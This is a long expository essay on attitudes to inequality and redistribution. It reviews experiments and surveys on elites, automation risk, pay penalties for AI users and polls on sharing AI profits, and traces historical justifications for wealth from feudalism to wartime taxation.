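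The rich also wanted lower taxes. Asked about the top income tax rate on a scale from −2 (much lower) to 2 (much higher), the rich averaged −0.37 and the others 0.11. On the estate tax, the averages were −0.71 and −0.28. Among people who voted in the 2016 presidential election, 47% of the rich and 37% of the others chose Donald Trump, who had promised tax cuts.

The gap in tax attitudes between rich people and others shrinks by up to a third, and the gap in voting by 45%, when one compares people who divided the workers' money similarly as spectators, according to University of Michigan's *What the wealthy consider 'fair' may not be equal to others* (2023). This correlation does not prove that fairness views caused the opposition to taxes. Most of the gap in tax attitudes also remains, and self-interest is an obvious possible explanation for it.

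Other common explanations had less support in the 2019 draft. The rich trusted the government about as much as everyone else, and they reported giving a larger share of their income to charity (6.5% versus 4.3%). They were also no more convinced than others that hard work matters more than luck for getting ahead.

### Business students and the price of equality

Few MBA students are rich yet, but graduates of elite universities are unusually likely to reach the top 1%. Alumni of Cornell's MBA programme include members of Congress and heads of large companies. Preuss and colleagues ran a spectator experiment with 271 Cornell MBA students during compulsory classes in 2023 and 2024. Each student faced the same three treatments as the earlier American and Norwegian spectators: luck, merit and costly redistribution.

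The table uses each MBA student's first decision, to match the design of most earlier studies. The figures for the public are averages from four American studies.

| Group | Luck | Performance | Luck, with costly redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell MBA students | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Cornell undergraduates in business | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Richest 5% (Cohn and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.52 | not tested |
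| American public | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.37 (one study) |

The MBA students accepted much more inequality from luck than the average American did, but the comparison is unreliable because estimates for the public vary so much between studies. The students' figure for luck did not differ significantly from two of the four public estimates, including the one by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden. The richest 5% accepted more inequality than other people in their own study, but slightly less than the average across all four studies.

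Their reaction to waste is more distinctive. Making redistribution costly raised the inequality they accepted by 0.21, about as much as performance did. The same cost raised it by only 0.01 in an earlier sample of Americans in general. Preuss and colleagues reanalysed that sample and found an increase of 0.17 among people with household incomes above $100,000, so the concern with waste extends beyond business schools.

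The difference matters for Trammell and Patel's incentive argument, which seemed unlikely to sway ordinary spectators but might have more effect on elites. If elites became convinced that a tax on machine owners wasted little, some of their opposition could disappear even if their views on desert stayed the same. But if they thought the tax would slow the building of new machines or drive capital abroad, their concern with efficiency would make them oppose it more strongly.

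Only 23% of the MBA students were meritocrats by the usual method, and 44% fitted none of the three fairness views. To understand the 44%, Preuss and colleagues looked at all of each student's decisions. About a fifth of the students were "moderates", who redistributed more after a coin toss than after a contest but still left the lucky worker with more. A moderate might leave all $6 with the better performer in a contest but split a coin-toss prize into $4 for the winner and $2 for the loser. She would then accept inequality of 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

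### Elite law students

Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela and two co-authors found a similar concern with efficiency in *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, a 2015 article in *Science*. Their elite participants were 208 Yale Law School students, tested in 2007, 2010 and 2013, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Economic Inequality*. The students played dictator games in which giving the other person a dollar sometimes cost the student more than a dollar and sometimes less.

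Varying the price of giving separates a taste for equality from a taste for efficiency. Suppose a student has $10, and the other person receives 50 cents for each dollar she gives up. To make their payoffs equal, she must give up $6.67, leaving each with $3.33. If the other person receives $2 for each dollar, she needs to give up only $3.33, and both end up with $6.67. As giving becomes more expensive, a student therefore gives up more if she cares mainly about equality and less if she cares mainly about the total.

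Boston University reports that Yale students who favoured efficiency outnumbered those who favoured equality by four to one. The ratio was about three to two among Berkeley undergraduates, and American adults in general split about evenly. The Yale students also put more weight on their own payoffs than the adults did. Yale students who favoured equality in the game were more likely to later take jobs at nonprofit organisations.

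Daniel Markovits, one of the researchers, called the result "an eliteness effect" in the Yale Daily News article *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*, partly because it also held for people with graduate degrees who earned more than $100,000. But Heinrich Nax and co-authors reported a failed replication in 2021 and argued that differences in procedure might explain the contrast between elites and the public. The Cornell students' choices are stronger evidence that future elites care about efficiency, because the students had no stake in them and followed a procedure close to the one in earlier studies of the public.

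Education may be part of the reason. Yale Law School assigns first-term students to instructors at random. In *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) used this to test whether teaching affects how students share money. Students whose instructors stressed traditional economic ideas emphasised efficiency more than students whose instructors drew on the humanities. If one term can change future lawyers' priorities, elites could also learn a new defence of inequality once an old one became less convincing.

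### Jobs, patents and charity

One existing defence is "trickle-down" economics, the claim that money left with the rich eventually benefits everyone, for example by creating jobs. An owner could make this argument without claiming to deserve anything. Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino (*Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution*, 2025) tested its appeal in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Americans transferred money from a real entrepreneur to a person with a low income.

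The participants were 1,146 people with household incomes above $150,000 and 1,200 with incomes below $30,000, roughly the richest and poorest fifths. Each made 16 decisions about how much of an entrepreneur's $50 to transfer. They learned whether the entrepreneur had founded or inherited the firm. Depending on the version, they also learned whether the firm had more than 1,000 employees or fewer than 5, whether it had obtained more than 180 patents in a year or none, or whether the entrepreneur had given more than $3,600 to charity or less than $20.

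Rich participants transferred 48.8% of the money on average, and poor participants 49.1%. Creating jobs made no difference to transfers in either group. Patents lowered transfers by about one percentage point among the rich and had no clear effect among the poor. Donations lowered transfers by about three points among the poor but did not affect transfers among the rich. Founders' small advantage over heirs did not differ significantly between the two groups.

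The rich believed in trickle-down more than the poor did. In the survey that followed, 57% of the rich said that the jobs the rich create are very or extremely important to the economy, compared with 30% of the poor. The percentages for innovation were almost the same as those for jobs. But hearing that an entrepreneur employed a thousand people did not make the rich more generous to him.

The experiment tested whether people reward an entrepreneur for benefits already provided, which is closer to desert than to a prediction about taxes, so this result does not show that trickle-down arguments are politically weak. People who make these arguments usually warn that a tax will destroy jobs, and taking at most $50 from the owner of a large firm will not. A rich voter could transfer half the $50 and still oppose a tax on firms because she expects it to cause layoffs.

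### Do elites depend on a belief in contribution?

Evidence is inconsistent on whether the rich believe more strongly than others that people earn their money. Cohn and colleagues found no difference in the United States, but in Brunetti and colleagues' study, 64% of rich participants thought that the rich are rich because of things they control, compared with 30% of poor participants.

As in surveys of the general public, question wording may explain some of this. Cohn and colleagues asked about getting ahead in life, while Brunetti and colleagues asked why rich people are rich, and counted talent as well as hard work among the things rich people control.

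In *Beyond Income*, Strehl-Pessina, Bergolo and Leites (2025) found that beliefs about merit were important in Uruguay. They linked survey answers to tax records so that they didn't have to rely on what people say they earn. Among 230 workers in the top 1%, 30% fully agreed that the government should reduce the gap between rich and poor, compared with 41% of those between the middle of the distribution and the top 1%. Support varied little across most of the distribution but dropped at the very top.

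The top 1% were also more right-wing, believed more in merit, trusted the government less and saw inequality as less excessive. When Strehl-Pessina and colleagues controlled for these and other views, about half the gap remained, and it was no longer statistically significant. Part of this explanation is close to circular, since opposing redistribution is part of what makes someone right-wing. The response rate was only 8.6%, though it was similar for the top 1% and everyone else.

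Interviews show more clearly what rich people mean by merit. In a 2021 study by the sociologist Katharina Hecht, top earners in Britain, many of whom worked in finance, tended to treat performance pay as a measure of the economic value a person had created, and therefore to consider even very high incomes deserved. A fund manager might defend a £2 million bonus by pointing to the £20 million she made for her clients, regardless of how many hours she worked or how much the whole market rose. On this view contribution means market value, so owners of robots could still claim to contribute after full automation.

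The spectator experiments allow a rough test of how much elites' acceptance of inequality depends on believing that income reflects contribution. If luck replaced performance as the only thing deciding income, the inequality that the richest 5% accept would fall from 0.52 to 0.27, compared with a fall from 0.47 to 0.15 among other Americans and from 0.61 to 0.43 among the MBA students. Losing the belief would therefore change elites' views less than the public's, and the gap between the richest 5% and everyone else would grow from 0.05 to about 0.12.

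This is an inference from small payments to online workers, and Cohn and colleagues could not establish that the distance is larger for luck. It also leaves out self-interest, which could keep members of the elite strongly opposed to taxes even if their view of fairness had changed.

Beliefs about merit still divided the rich among themselves. In the 2019 draft, each additional point by which a rich person rated hard work above luck went with 0.18 points less support for a higher top tax rate. The average rich person rated hard work 1.75 points higher. If the correlation reflected cause and effect, coming to see the two as equally important would raise her support by

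0.18 × 1.75 ≈ 0.32 points.

That is two thirds of the 0.48-point gap between the rich and everyone else. The true effect is probably smaller, since some people may believe in hard work partly because they dislike taxes. Even so, the figure is a reason to doubt that losing the belief would have little effect on elites.

### Founders and heirs

Automation could also change who is rich. Many rich Americans today built a business or rose through a career, but Trammell and Patel expect ownership to pass eventually to heirs. People who became rich seem to judge inequality differently from people who were born rich.

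Cohn and colleagues asked participants to place their household in the national income distribution, now and when they were growing up. People who had climbed further redistributed less. A rise of 40 percentile points, for example from the 50th to the 90th, accounted for about half the difference in redistribution between the richest 5% and everyone else. People whose wealth came mainly from their own business or from investments also redistributed less. People born into wealth had views of fairness similar to the general public's.

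Koo, Piff and Shariff (2022), in *If I Could Do It, So Can They*, surveyed 1,032 well-off Americans and found that those who had become rich sympathised less with the poor than those born rich. Those who had become rich thought it was easier to improve one's position in life, and people who thought so tended to sympathise less with the poor and support redistribution less. The paper also found that Americans expect the opposite, that people who became rich will be more sympathetic than people born rich.

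Becoming rich may have made these people more accepting of inequality. A woman who grew up poor and now runs a company has seen her own effort succeed, and may underestimate how many equally determined people failed. But people who were already comfortable with inequality may also have been more willing to start businesses and compete for promotions. The experiment on winning described earlier found little sign that success makes people less generous when they know what caused it, which somewhat favours the second explanation.

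Either explanation implies that elite opinion could move towards more redistribution if heirs replaced the self-made. Heirs would not have risen from lower incomes, and competition would not have selected them for tolerating inequality. Suppose self-made rich people accept inequality of 0.32 from luck and heirs accept 0.15, the same as the public. An elite with 70% self-made members would accept 0.27 on average, and one with 30% would accept 0.20.

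This prediction is also an inference, and it could be wrong for several reasons. Children who inherit their parents' shares may also adopt their politics. Most people who report a wealthy childhood today have had jobs, so they are not much like heirs who have never worked. The category of self-made wealth is also loose, since it includes anyone who named financial investments as their main source of wealth, even if a relative provided the original money. And heirs who judge strangers' incomes as the public does may still oppose a tax on their own, as the Swedish lottery winners did, even though winning did not strengthen their belief in hard work.

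It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people with the largest fortunes. About half of Cohn and colleagues' rich participants belonged to the top 1%, which in their data required an income of $750,000 or financial assets of $5 million. A billionaire has at least 200 times that much wealth. Koo and colleagues did not recruit multimillionaires or billionaires, as PsyPost notes, and some of their participants had household incomes only a little above $80,000. The Uruguayan survey covered only people with some income from work, so it left out anyone who lived entirely on capital. In the American sample, the top 1% opposed higher taxes more than the next 4% did, so billionaires may oppose them even more.

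Rich people's views also differ by industry. In a 2019 article, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra found that American technology entrepreneurs supported redistribution but opposed much government regulation, an unusual combination among economic elites. A shift of wealth from one industry to another could therefore change what the rich as a group want, even if no individual changed their mind. However, the survey predates the AI boom and covered entrepreneurs whose companies still depended on many skilled employees.

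A transition to full automation might therefore affect elite opinion in two stages. At first, an AI boom would create many new founders, investors and highly paid engineers. Present evidence suggests they would be especially tolerant of inequality and confident that they had earned their wealth. Heirs would become the majority of the rich only decades later. They might be more open to redistribution in principle, but they would own a much larger share of everything the government could tax.

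## Surveys and experiments on automation and AI

Most of the studies above looked at fortunes unrelated to automation. Researchers have also asked people about automation directly, but much of this work concerns the fear of losing a job rather than who deserves what. A call-centre worker may want higher unemployment benefits because she expects to lose her job to software. She may also think the software company's owners do not deserve their profits, but she could hold either view without the other.

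Both views could lead to higher taxes, but only the view about profits is directly relevant to whether people accept less inequality as income stops tracking contribution.

### Redistribution as insurance

In the self-interest benchmark, a voter considers only her current income. *Automation and the Welfare State* (Thewissen and Rueda, 2019) builds on later models in which she also considers her possible future income. Taxes and transfers then work like insurance, because she pays in while she is employed and benefits if she loses her job.

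Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year in a country with a mean income of $50,000, where the government taxes all income at 20% and shares the revenue equally. She pays $12,000 and gets back $10,000, so the scheme costs her $2,000 a year. If she loses her job to software and earns nothing, she gains $10,000. On average, the scheme benefits her if her chance of losing the job is above one in six. If she dislikes risk, her threshold for wanting the scheme will be lower.

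Thewissen and Rueda expect risk to matter more to people with higher incomes, because they have more to lose. In this example, each extra 10 percentage points of risk makes the scheme worth $1,200 more to the bookkeeper but $600 more to someone who earns $30,000. Well-paid professionals could therefore come to favour redistribution if AI threatened their salaries, whatever they thought about desert.

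Thewissen and Rueda measured automation risk by how much routine work an occupation involves compared with manual and abstract work. Bookkeeping can count as routine even though it requires long training. In surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, they found that vulnerability to automation was an important influence on demand for redistribution.

Van Hoorn (2022), in *Automatability of Work and Preferences for Redistribution*, measured each occupation's automation risk by averaging its workers' answers to a 1997 survey question about whether computers and robots would create or destroy jobs. He then compared these averages with the political views of more than 170,000 people in up to 32 countries. An increase of one standard deviation (SD) in an occupation's risk was associated with about 0.05 SD more support for redistribution, similar to the difference between women and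 men.

This effect is small. A difference of two standard deviations in risk would correspond to 0.1 SD in support, while egalitarians and libertarians in Harrs and Sterba's American sample differed by 0.88 SD. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different questions. Van Hoorn may also have underestimated the effect of risk, since the 1997 question was about jobs in general, not the respondent's own.

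People choose their occupations, and someone who values security might take a clerical job and favour a generous welfare state for the same reason. Van Hoorn adjusted for education, values and political views, and found that people also wanted more redistribution if their partner's occupation was at risk of automation. People's choice of their own job cannot easily explain this result, although couples may share political views.

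Automation risk is associated with greater support for some welfare policies but not others. Busemeyer and Sahm, in *Social investment, redistribution or basic income*, found that Europeans at greater risk were more supportive of redistribution but less supportive of social investment, such as education and training. *Automation and the future of the welfare state* (2020) found no association in 21 European countries between automation risk and support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

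*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found little evidence that workers in Spain who worried about technology wanted more government compensation. They wanted the government to slow the technology down. That would preserve the link between work and income, whereas redistribution would help people live with the loss of that link.

### Experiments that change people's fear of automation

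Information experiments avoid the problem of occupational choice. In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three. According to a Berkman Klein Center summary, making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia note in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) that the information Zhang gave participants did change their beliefs about the risk.

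In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh found a clearer response. They surveyed 4,284 American workers in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. On average, participants thought they had a 35% chance of losing their job to automation within ten years. Among those who received no further information, people who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while people who were certain they would lose their jobs wanted a rate of about a third.

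The other participants, about half the sample, saw an estimate of the risk in their occupation. It was the average guess of similar workers in a 2020 survey, though the researchers told some participants that it came from expert economists. Whether the estimate was good or bad news depended on what the participant had expected. For example, a driver who put her risk at 10% and then saw an estimate of 70% received news 60 percentage points worse than she expected.

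News that was 50 to 100 points worse than expected raised the preferred average income tax by 4 percentage points and support for redistribution by 0.34 SD. Good news did not systematically reduce support. People's preferred monthly basic income rose by 0.77 on a logarithmic scale. This could mean that everyone's preferred amount more than doubled, or that one person in nine switched from wanting nothing to wanting $1,000 a month and nobody else changed their mind.

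Golin and Rauh's experiment suggests that the correlation between fear of job loss and support for redistribution is only partly causal. Across participants, going from no fear to certainty of job loss was associated with 0.87 SD more support. Information that was 100 points worse than expected raised support by only 0.22 SD. If participants fully believed the information, the effect of fear accounts for about a quarter of the correlation. If their beliefs moved only halfway towards it, the effect accounts for about half. The margin of error on the information's effect runs from nearly zero to about twice the estimate.

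Golin and Rauh also asked what tax rate people wanted on income from robots, which comes closest to a question about owners. Information that was 100 points worse than expected raised this rate by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for the income tax. If bad news had made workers think that owners deserved less, they should have raised their preferred robot tax much more than their preferred income tax. The similar increases look more like a demand for insurance, which either tax could fund.

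Some of the best-paid workers were the most afraid of losing their jobs to automation. Those under 40 in the top tenth of earners put the chance at nearly 50%, compared with less than 30% for older workers in the same tenth. Young professionals may therefore have a stronger reason to want insurance than their salaries suggest. Their fear might not help them get it, though, because there were some signs that bad news made people less inclined to vote.

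Golin and Rauh's results suggest one possible reason why other experiments found so little effect. The information was bad news for about 55% of participants and good news for almost everyone else, so on average it was only 2.4 points worse than they expected. An experiment that reports only the average effect could miss a strong response among people who receive bad news. This cannot fully explain Zhang's results, since some participants in that study also learned about the risk to their own jobs.

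Responses to the same news can also cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany in February and March 2019. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment, but only about a quarter worried about losing their own job. Some participants then read about research that found no overall job losses from robots. Reading this reduced their concern about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. People who were already optimistic about technology then wanted less government intervention, those with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change their policy views.

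The way a message describes automation may affect support for redistribution as much as the risk of automation does. Golin and Rauh report that Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, found that messages that heightened concerns about fairness increased support for redistribution. Jeffrey and Konstantinos Matakos (2024) also link demand for redistribution to the perceived unfairness of losing a job to automation.

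However, automation may make the recipients of redistribution seem more deserving without making the rich seem less deserving. Most people would agree that a bookkeeper replaced by software has done nothing wrong, and some may want the government to help her for that reason. They could still think that the software's owner deserves all of the profit.

### Generative AI and workers who expect to gain

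Generative AI such as ChatGPT can do much of the work of the educated people whom earlier automation mostly helped. Many of them expect to benefit again. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI supported redistribution less. They also supported left-wing and right-wing populist parties less and the mainstream right more.

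The study's explanation is that exposed workers expect AI to raise their pay by making them more productive, and think this gain will outweigh the risk of replacement. If the bookkeeper thought AI would raise her salary from $60,000 to $90,000, she would expect the 20% tax to cost her $8,000 a year instead of $2,000. Self-interest would then make her less willing to support redistribution. By the same reasoning, her view could reverse if AI started replacing bookkeepers instead of assisting them.

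Haslberger and colleagues tested what happens when people use the technology themselves. In July 2023, before most workplaces had adopted generative AI, they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. All of them improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

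Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat or want the government to limit it. It did not make them more afraid of losing their jobs, but they placed themselves further to the left and gave more support to government-provided training. Support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose, but these increases were only marginally significant.

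A desire for insurance cannot easily explain this result, because participants saw no greater risk to themselves. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants felt safe but worried about others who might lose their jobs through no fault of their own. They proposed this explanation after the experiment contradicted their prediction that using AI would increase fear. Their explanation does not account for why men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale while women's fell by about the same amount.

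Full automation would also change the insurance motive. People want insurance while they might lose their jobs. Once hardly anyone had a job, people without assets would still gain from redistribution, but owners would have no salaries to insure, so well-paid people's insurance reason for supporting it would disappear.

### Less credit and lower pay for AI users

Other experiments test whether people think income earned with AI is less deserved. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants, who consistently paid less to workers who had used AI. This held for employees and freelancers, for required payments and optional bonuses, and for work of the same quality. In two of the studies, participants set the pay of real gig workers.

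According to Kim and colleagues, participants cut AI users' pay because they thought these workers deserved less credit. The effect was weaker when cutting pay seemed less permissible, for example because a worker had a strict employment contract. AI could therefore widen the gap between workers with secure contracts and those whose clients can pay them less for the same result.

The lower pay for designers who used AI suggests that people care how much of the work a designer did herself, as well as what she produced. If they measured contribution only by output, two designers who delivered equally good logos would deserve equal pay. This is compatible with the evidence on market luck, because people may reward both effort and usefulness, and using AI can reduce a designer's effort without making her work less useful.

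People may also pay less for work done with AI because AI makes it cheaper to produce. A client who learns that a logo took twenty minutes may think $100 is enough, just as she would expect a discount from a printer with a faster machine. The results on credit suggest that this is not the whole explanation. But the studies measured participants' views about credit without randomly varying them, so it is hard to say how much of the pay cut those views caused.

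In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, Vesely and Amaris (2025) had 750 participants choose between hypothetical income distributions. AI use could have caused the original income gap in some scenarios but not in others. Participants preferred a more equal distribution when AI could be the cause. Vesely and Amaris describe the shift as not dramatic and say that, on its own, it does not call for a fundamental change in redistributive policy.

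This supports the prediction that acceptance would fall, though only modestly. It is unclear which feature of AI mattered to participants. They may have thought that AI users worked less, that access to AI was a matter of luck, or that AI was harming other workers.

The reaction may also depend on the kind of work. *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work* (Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectator experiment designed to test this. British workers either count zeros in a grid or write a short children's story, with or without a chatbot. Spectators learn which worker relied more on AI before they decide whether to redistribute the better performer's €6. Campigotto and colleagues predict that AI will make spectators redistribute more for stories but not for counting, because people may see a chatbot as a useful tool in routine work but as cheating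 in creative work.

### Paying to punish AI users

Some people dislike AI use enough to give up money to punish it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people £0.20 for each correct count of emojis in five grids, for example frogs hidden among pieces of broccoli. Some participants could click a button to see the answer from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the answer was always right.

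In the second phase, 491 other people from the United Kingdom each received £0.40, which they could keep or use to destroy the bonuses of participants who had counted all five grids correctly. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of someone's £1 bonus, and nobody received the destroyed money. They made separate decisions about people who had used the model for none, some or all of the grids, and about people who had no access to it.

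On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the model for every grid. Destroying 36 pence cost them about 7 pence. They destroyed more of a person's bonus the more grids that person had solved with the model.

In similar games, some people destroy others' money for no apparent reason, so the 36% is not all a reaction to AI. The increase with each additional use of AI is better evidence that AI mattered. But each participant judged 13 cases that differed mainly in how much the person had used AI, which may have encouraged them to treat the cases differently.

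People who reported that they had not used the model also lost more than people whose lack of use was visible, apparently because participants doubted their honesty. Heavy users who admitted their use lost less than those whose use was visible. An owner who openly lives on income from machines would not give people this reason for suspicion.

The counts were also useless to anyone else. The bonus was meant only to reward counting, and someone who clicked a button five times had avoided doing it. The results on market luck suggest that people might react less harshly to an AI user who produced something valuable, such as a working program or a correct diagnosis.

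### Why an owner is a different case

Suppose a client agrees to pay a translator $500 and then learns that AI wrote most of the translation. He may think $300 is enough, because he was paying for her skill and effort and received less of both than he expected. The owner of an automated translation service never claimed to translate anything. She can justify her income by saying that she paid for the system, risked her savings on it or provides something customers want, all of which could be true even if she did no work.

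It also matters who gets the credit that the translator loses. The client might give it to the engineers who built the AI, the company that owns it or the people whose writing trained it, or he might think nobody deserves it. Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with all these views. If the credit goes to the owner, the attitude that lowers the translator's pay would also help justify the owner's profits, but if it goes to the people whose writing trained the AI, the same attitude would support sharing those profits widely.

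People also judge an AI user against others who do the same work unaided. A student who counts every frog herself may resent someone who earns the same £1 by clicking a button. Under full automation, nobody would need to do the work by hand, so that comparison would matter much less. Owners and non-owners would both be idle, and they would dispute who should own the machines.

The participant who used the model for all five grids most resembles a machine's owner, since the model did nearly all her work. Participants still left her 64% of her bonus on average, although some may have done so only because destroying more would have cost them money. But she had neither bought nor inherited the model, and everyone in her group could use it for free. An owner has an exclusive right to the machine, and people may think this either strengthens the owner's claim to the income or makes the income unfair.

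### Polls on sharing the gains from AI

Participants in these experiments were never asked to judge an owner whose machines did all the work. The German study of wealth taxes and the American study of billionaires were about rich individuals, but neither described a fortune that came from automation. The nearest evidence comes from polls about taking some of AI companies' wealth.

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults and found that 69% supported such a transfer, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*. Landymore (2026), in *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*, instead describes the 69% as a share of American employees, who may feel more threatened by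 AI than retired people do.

The support is striking because the proposal is so far-reaching. Stumpf and Uebelmesser's German participants were less willing to impose even a one-time 10% tax on a particular millionaire. The countries and questions differed, which may explain part of the contrast. People may also find it easier to take shares from a large company than money from a person whose life story they have just read.

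The poll does not show that Americans think AI profits are undeserved. Stanciuc links the support to layoffs. Technology companies made nearly a third of American job cuts in the first half of 2026 while increasing their spending on AI. Many supporters may want insurance or be angry about job losses. Others may want compensation because AI companies trained their systems on people's writing and art without permission, which Landymore lists among the reasons for hostility to AI. This last reason is a claim about desert, but it concerns what the public contributed rather than how hard the owners worked.

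Support may also fall once people hear objections. Stanciuc mentions property rights, the risk of discouraging investment and the influence of a poll's wording. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey in which people read short arguments for and against economic policies before taking a side. CSAIP, which promotes policies for sharing the gains from AI, ran the survey with the polling firm Blue Rose Research and tested 79 ideas.

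After the arguments, 61 of the policies still had more supporters than opponents. The twelve most popular led by at least 40 percentage points, which means at least 70% were in favour, because respondents had no "undecided" option. Policies about jobs and training had significantly more support than those about taxes, income support or ownership. CSAIP notes that the tax and ownership proposals were also among the least familiar.

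Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support. So did 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI, if CSAIP counted support in the same way throughout. The second group may have been more familiar or less ambitious, so the comparison does not prove that mentioning AI reduces support.

Job policies are popular, which suggests that many Americans want to keep income tied to work. A retraining programme helps a displaced bookkeeper earn a salary again, and people can support it without deciding whether anyone deserves income from machines. Retraining would have little purpose if employers no longer needed human workers. Its supporters would then have to choose among less popular policies, such as new taxes and public ownership, or accept that people without assets would have very little.

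A spectator experiment could test more directly what people think of owners. Neither of two participants would work, but a machine owned by one of them would make something a buyer wanted. The researchers would vary whether the owner had built the machine, bought it with past wages, inherited it or won it in a lottery. If spectators left a large gap between the two participants' incomes only when the owner had built or bought the machine, they would still be judging by contribution. If they left the same large gap in all four cases, they would be accepting ownership itself as a justification.

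## Justifications for inequality other than contribution

People who did nothing to earn their income may still want to believe that it is rightfully theirs, and want others to believe it too. Elites have previously defended wealth on grounds other than work, and some AI leaders, investors and commentators have suggested grounds that could still apply under full automation.

### Why fortunate people want to feel entitled

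Writing in 1913, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that fortunate people are rarely content with being fortunate. They also want to believe that they have a right to their good fortune, and that less fortunate people are getting what they deserve. Religions often met this need by treating illness and misfortune as signs of a god's anger or of secret guilt, which implied that healthy and rich people had nothing to be ashamed of. Weber called this a theodicy of good fortune. (A theodicy is usually an explanation of why a just god allows suffering.)

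If Weber was right, the wish for a justification does not depend on work, so people who lost one justification would look for another. However, his account is an interpretation of religious history, and the Swedish lottery winners did not become more convinced that success comes from hard work. They may have felt entitled to their prizes for some other reason.

Weber also described how a charismatic leader's authority can pass to successors. The leader's authority comes from personal heroism or revelation. Successors turn it into something they can inherit, because privileged groups want their position to look like established rights and not merely power. The heirs of an AI founder might rely on the founder's reputation in the same way.

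### From birth to property to merit

Piketty's *Capital and Ideology* examines how societies have justified inequality since the Middle Ages. According to Mann's review in the London Review of Books, the book starts with feudal societies made up of clergy, warrior nobles and commoners. Each group's privileges were tied to its role. This justification rested on the contribution of the class as a whole, so a nobleman who never fought could still keep his land.

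After the French Revolution, "ownership societies" treated private property as sacred, and in theory anyone could acquire it. They took this principle so far that when slavery was abolished, governments generally compensated the slave owners, not the people who had been enslaved. A planter did not have to argue that he had earned his wealth, because he had owned it lawfully. In 1825 France made Haiti, where slaves had won their freedom, pay for what the French state and its planters had lost. The interest alone came to 15% of Haiti's national product each year, and Haiti was still paying in the 1950s.

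Elites increasingly used merit to justify their position as the vote spread. In 1872, a year after the revolutionary Paris Commune, Émile Boutmy helped found a school for the French ruling class. He wrote that under majority rule, the upper classes could stay in power only by "invoking the rights of the most capable". Piketty takes this as evidence that they invented meritocracy to protect their property from universal suffrage.

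Boutmy was unusually open about replacing one justification with another, but he moved towards merit, whereas automation might push elites away from it. His statement shows that he thought the upper classes needed a new argument, but not that the argument persuaded anyone else. Mann makes a similar objection to the whole book, saying that Piketty treats justifications as arguments that self-interested people choose and explains less well why some of them come to seem like common sense. Only some of the arguments that owners of machines might choose would convince people who owned nothing.

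### Wartime taxes on the rich

The political scientists Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, ask which arguments have actually led governments to tax wealth. They collected top tax rates on income and inheritance in 20 countries since 1800, and distinguish three ideas of fairness in debates about those rates:

- **Equal treatment:** everyone should pay the same rate.
- **Ability to pay:** the rich should pay a higher rate because each dollar is a smaller sacrifice for them.
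- **Compensation:** the rich should pay more because the government has favoured them in some other way.

They conclude that compensation has been the most powerful argument, mainly during the two world wars. Governments conscripted men but not capital, and owners of capital profited from wartime demand. The British Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labour.

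*Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their book, reports that the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the First World War, and from 10% to 17% in the others. It also reports that compensatory arguments made up less than 6% of the fairness arguments in the British Parliament before the war and 62% once it had begun.

Other explanations fit the data less well. In 1900, top rates were lower on average in countries where all men could vote than in other countries. Governments also tended only weakly to raise taxes on the rich when inequality was high. An earlier article, *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), found much the same for inheritance taxes, which rose with mass mobilisation but not clearly with the right to vote.

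The connection between war and taxes is better established than the explanation for it. Hemel points out that conscripting young men would justify taxing everyone who stayed at home, not just the rich. The top American rate also stayed above 90% for over a decade after the Korean War, when many of the people paying it had themselves fought in the Second World War. And the parliamentary figures include some arguments unrelated to war, such as the claim that the rich should pay more income tax because the poor pay more of the taxes on goods.

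Another review, the Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, adds that governments needed revenue, wanted to limit inflation and hoped that paying taxes would make civilians feel part of the war effort. The share of American workers who paid federal income tax rose from 7% in 1939 to 66% in 1944. Scheve and Stasavage reply that a need for money explains why governments taxed everybody more, but not why they raised rates so much more for the rich.

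Hemel's other explanation, bargaining power, suggests that automation would make redistribution harder to secure. Governments needed millions of soldiers, so ordinary people could demand something in return, whatever arguments politicians used. If machines did the fighting as well as the work, people without capital would have nothing comparable to withhold. On the other hand, Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But today's pensioners once worked, and they have votes and working relatives.

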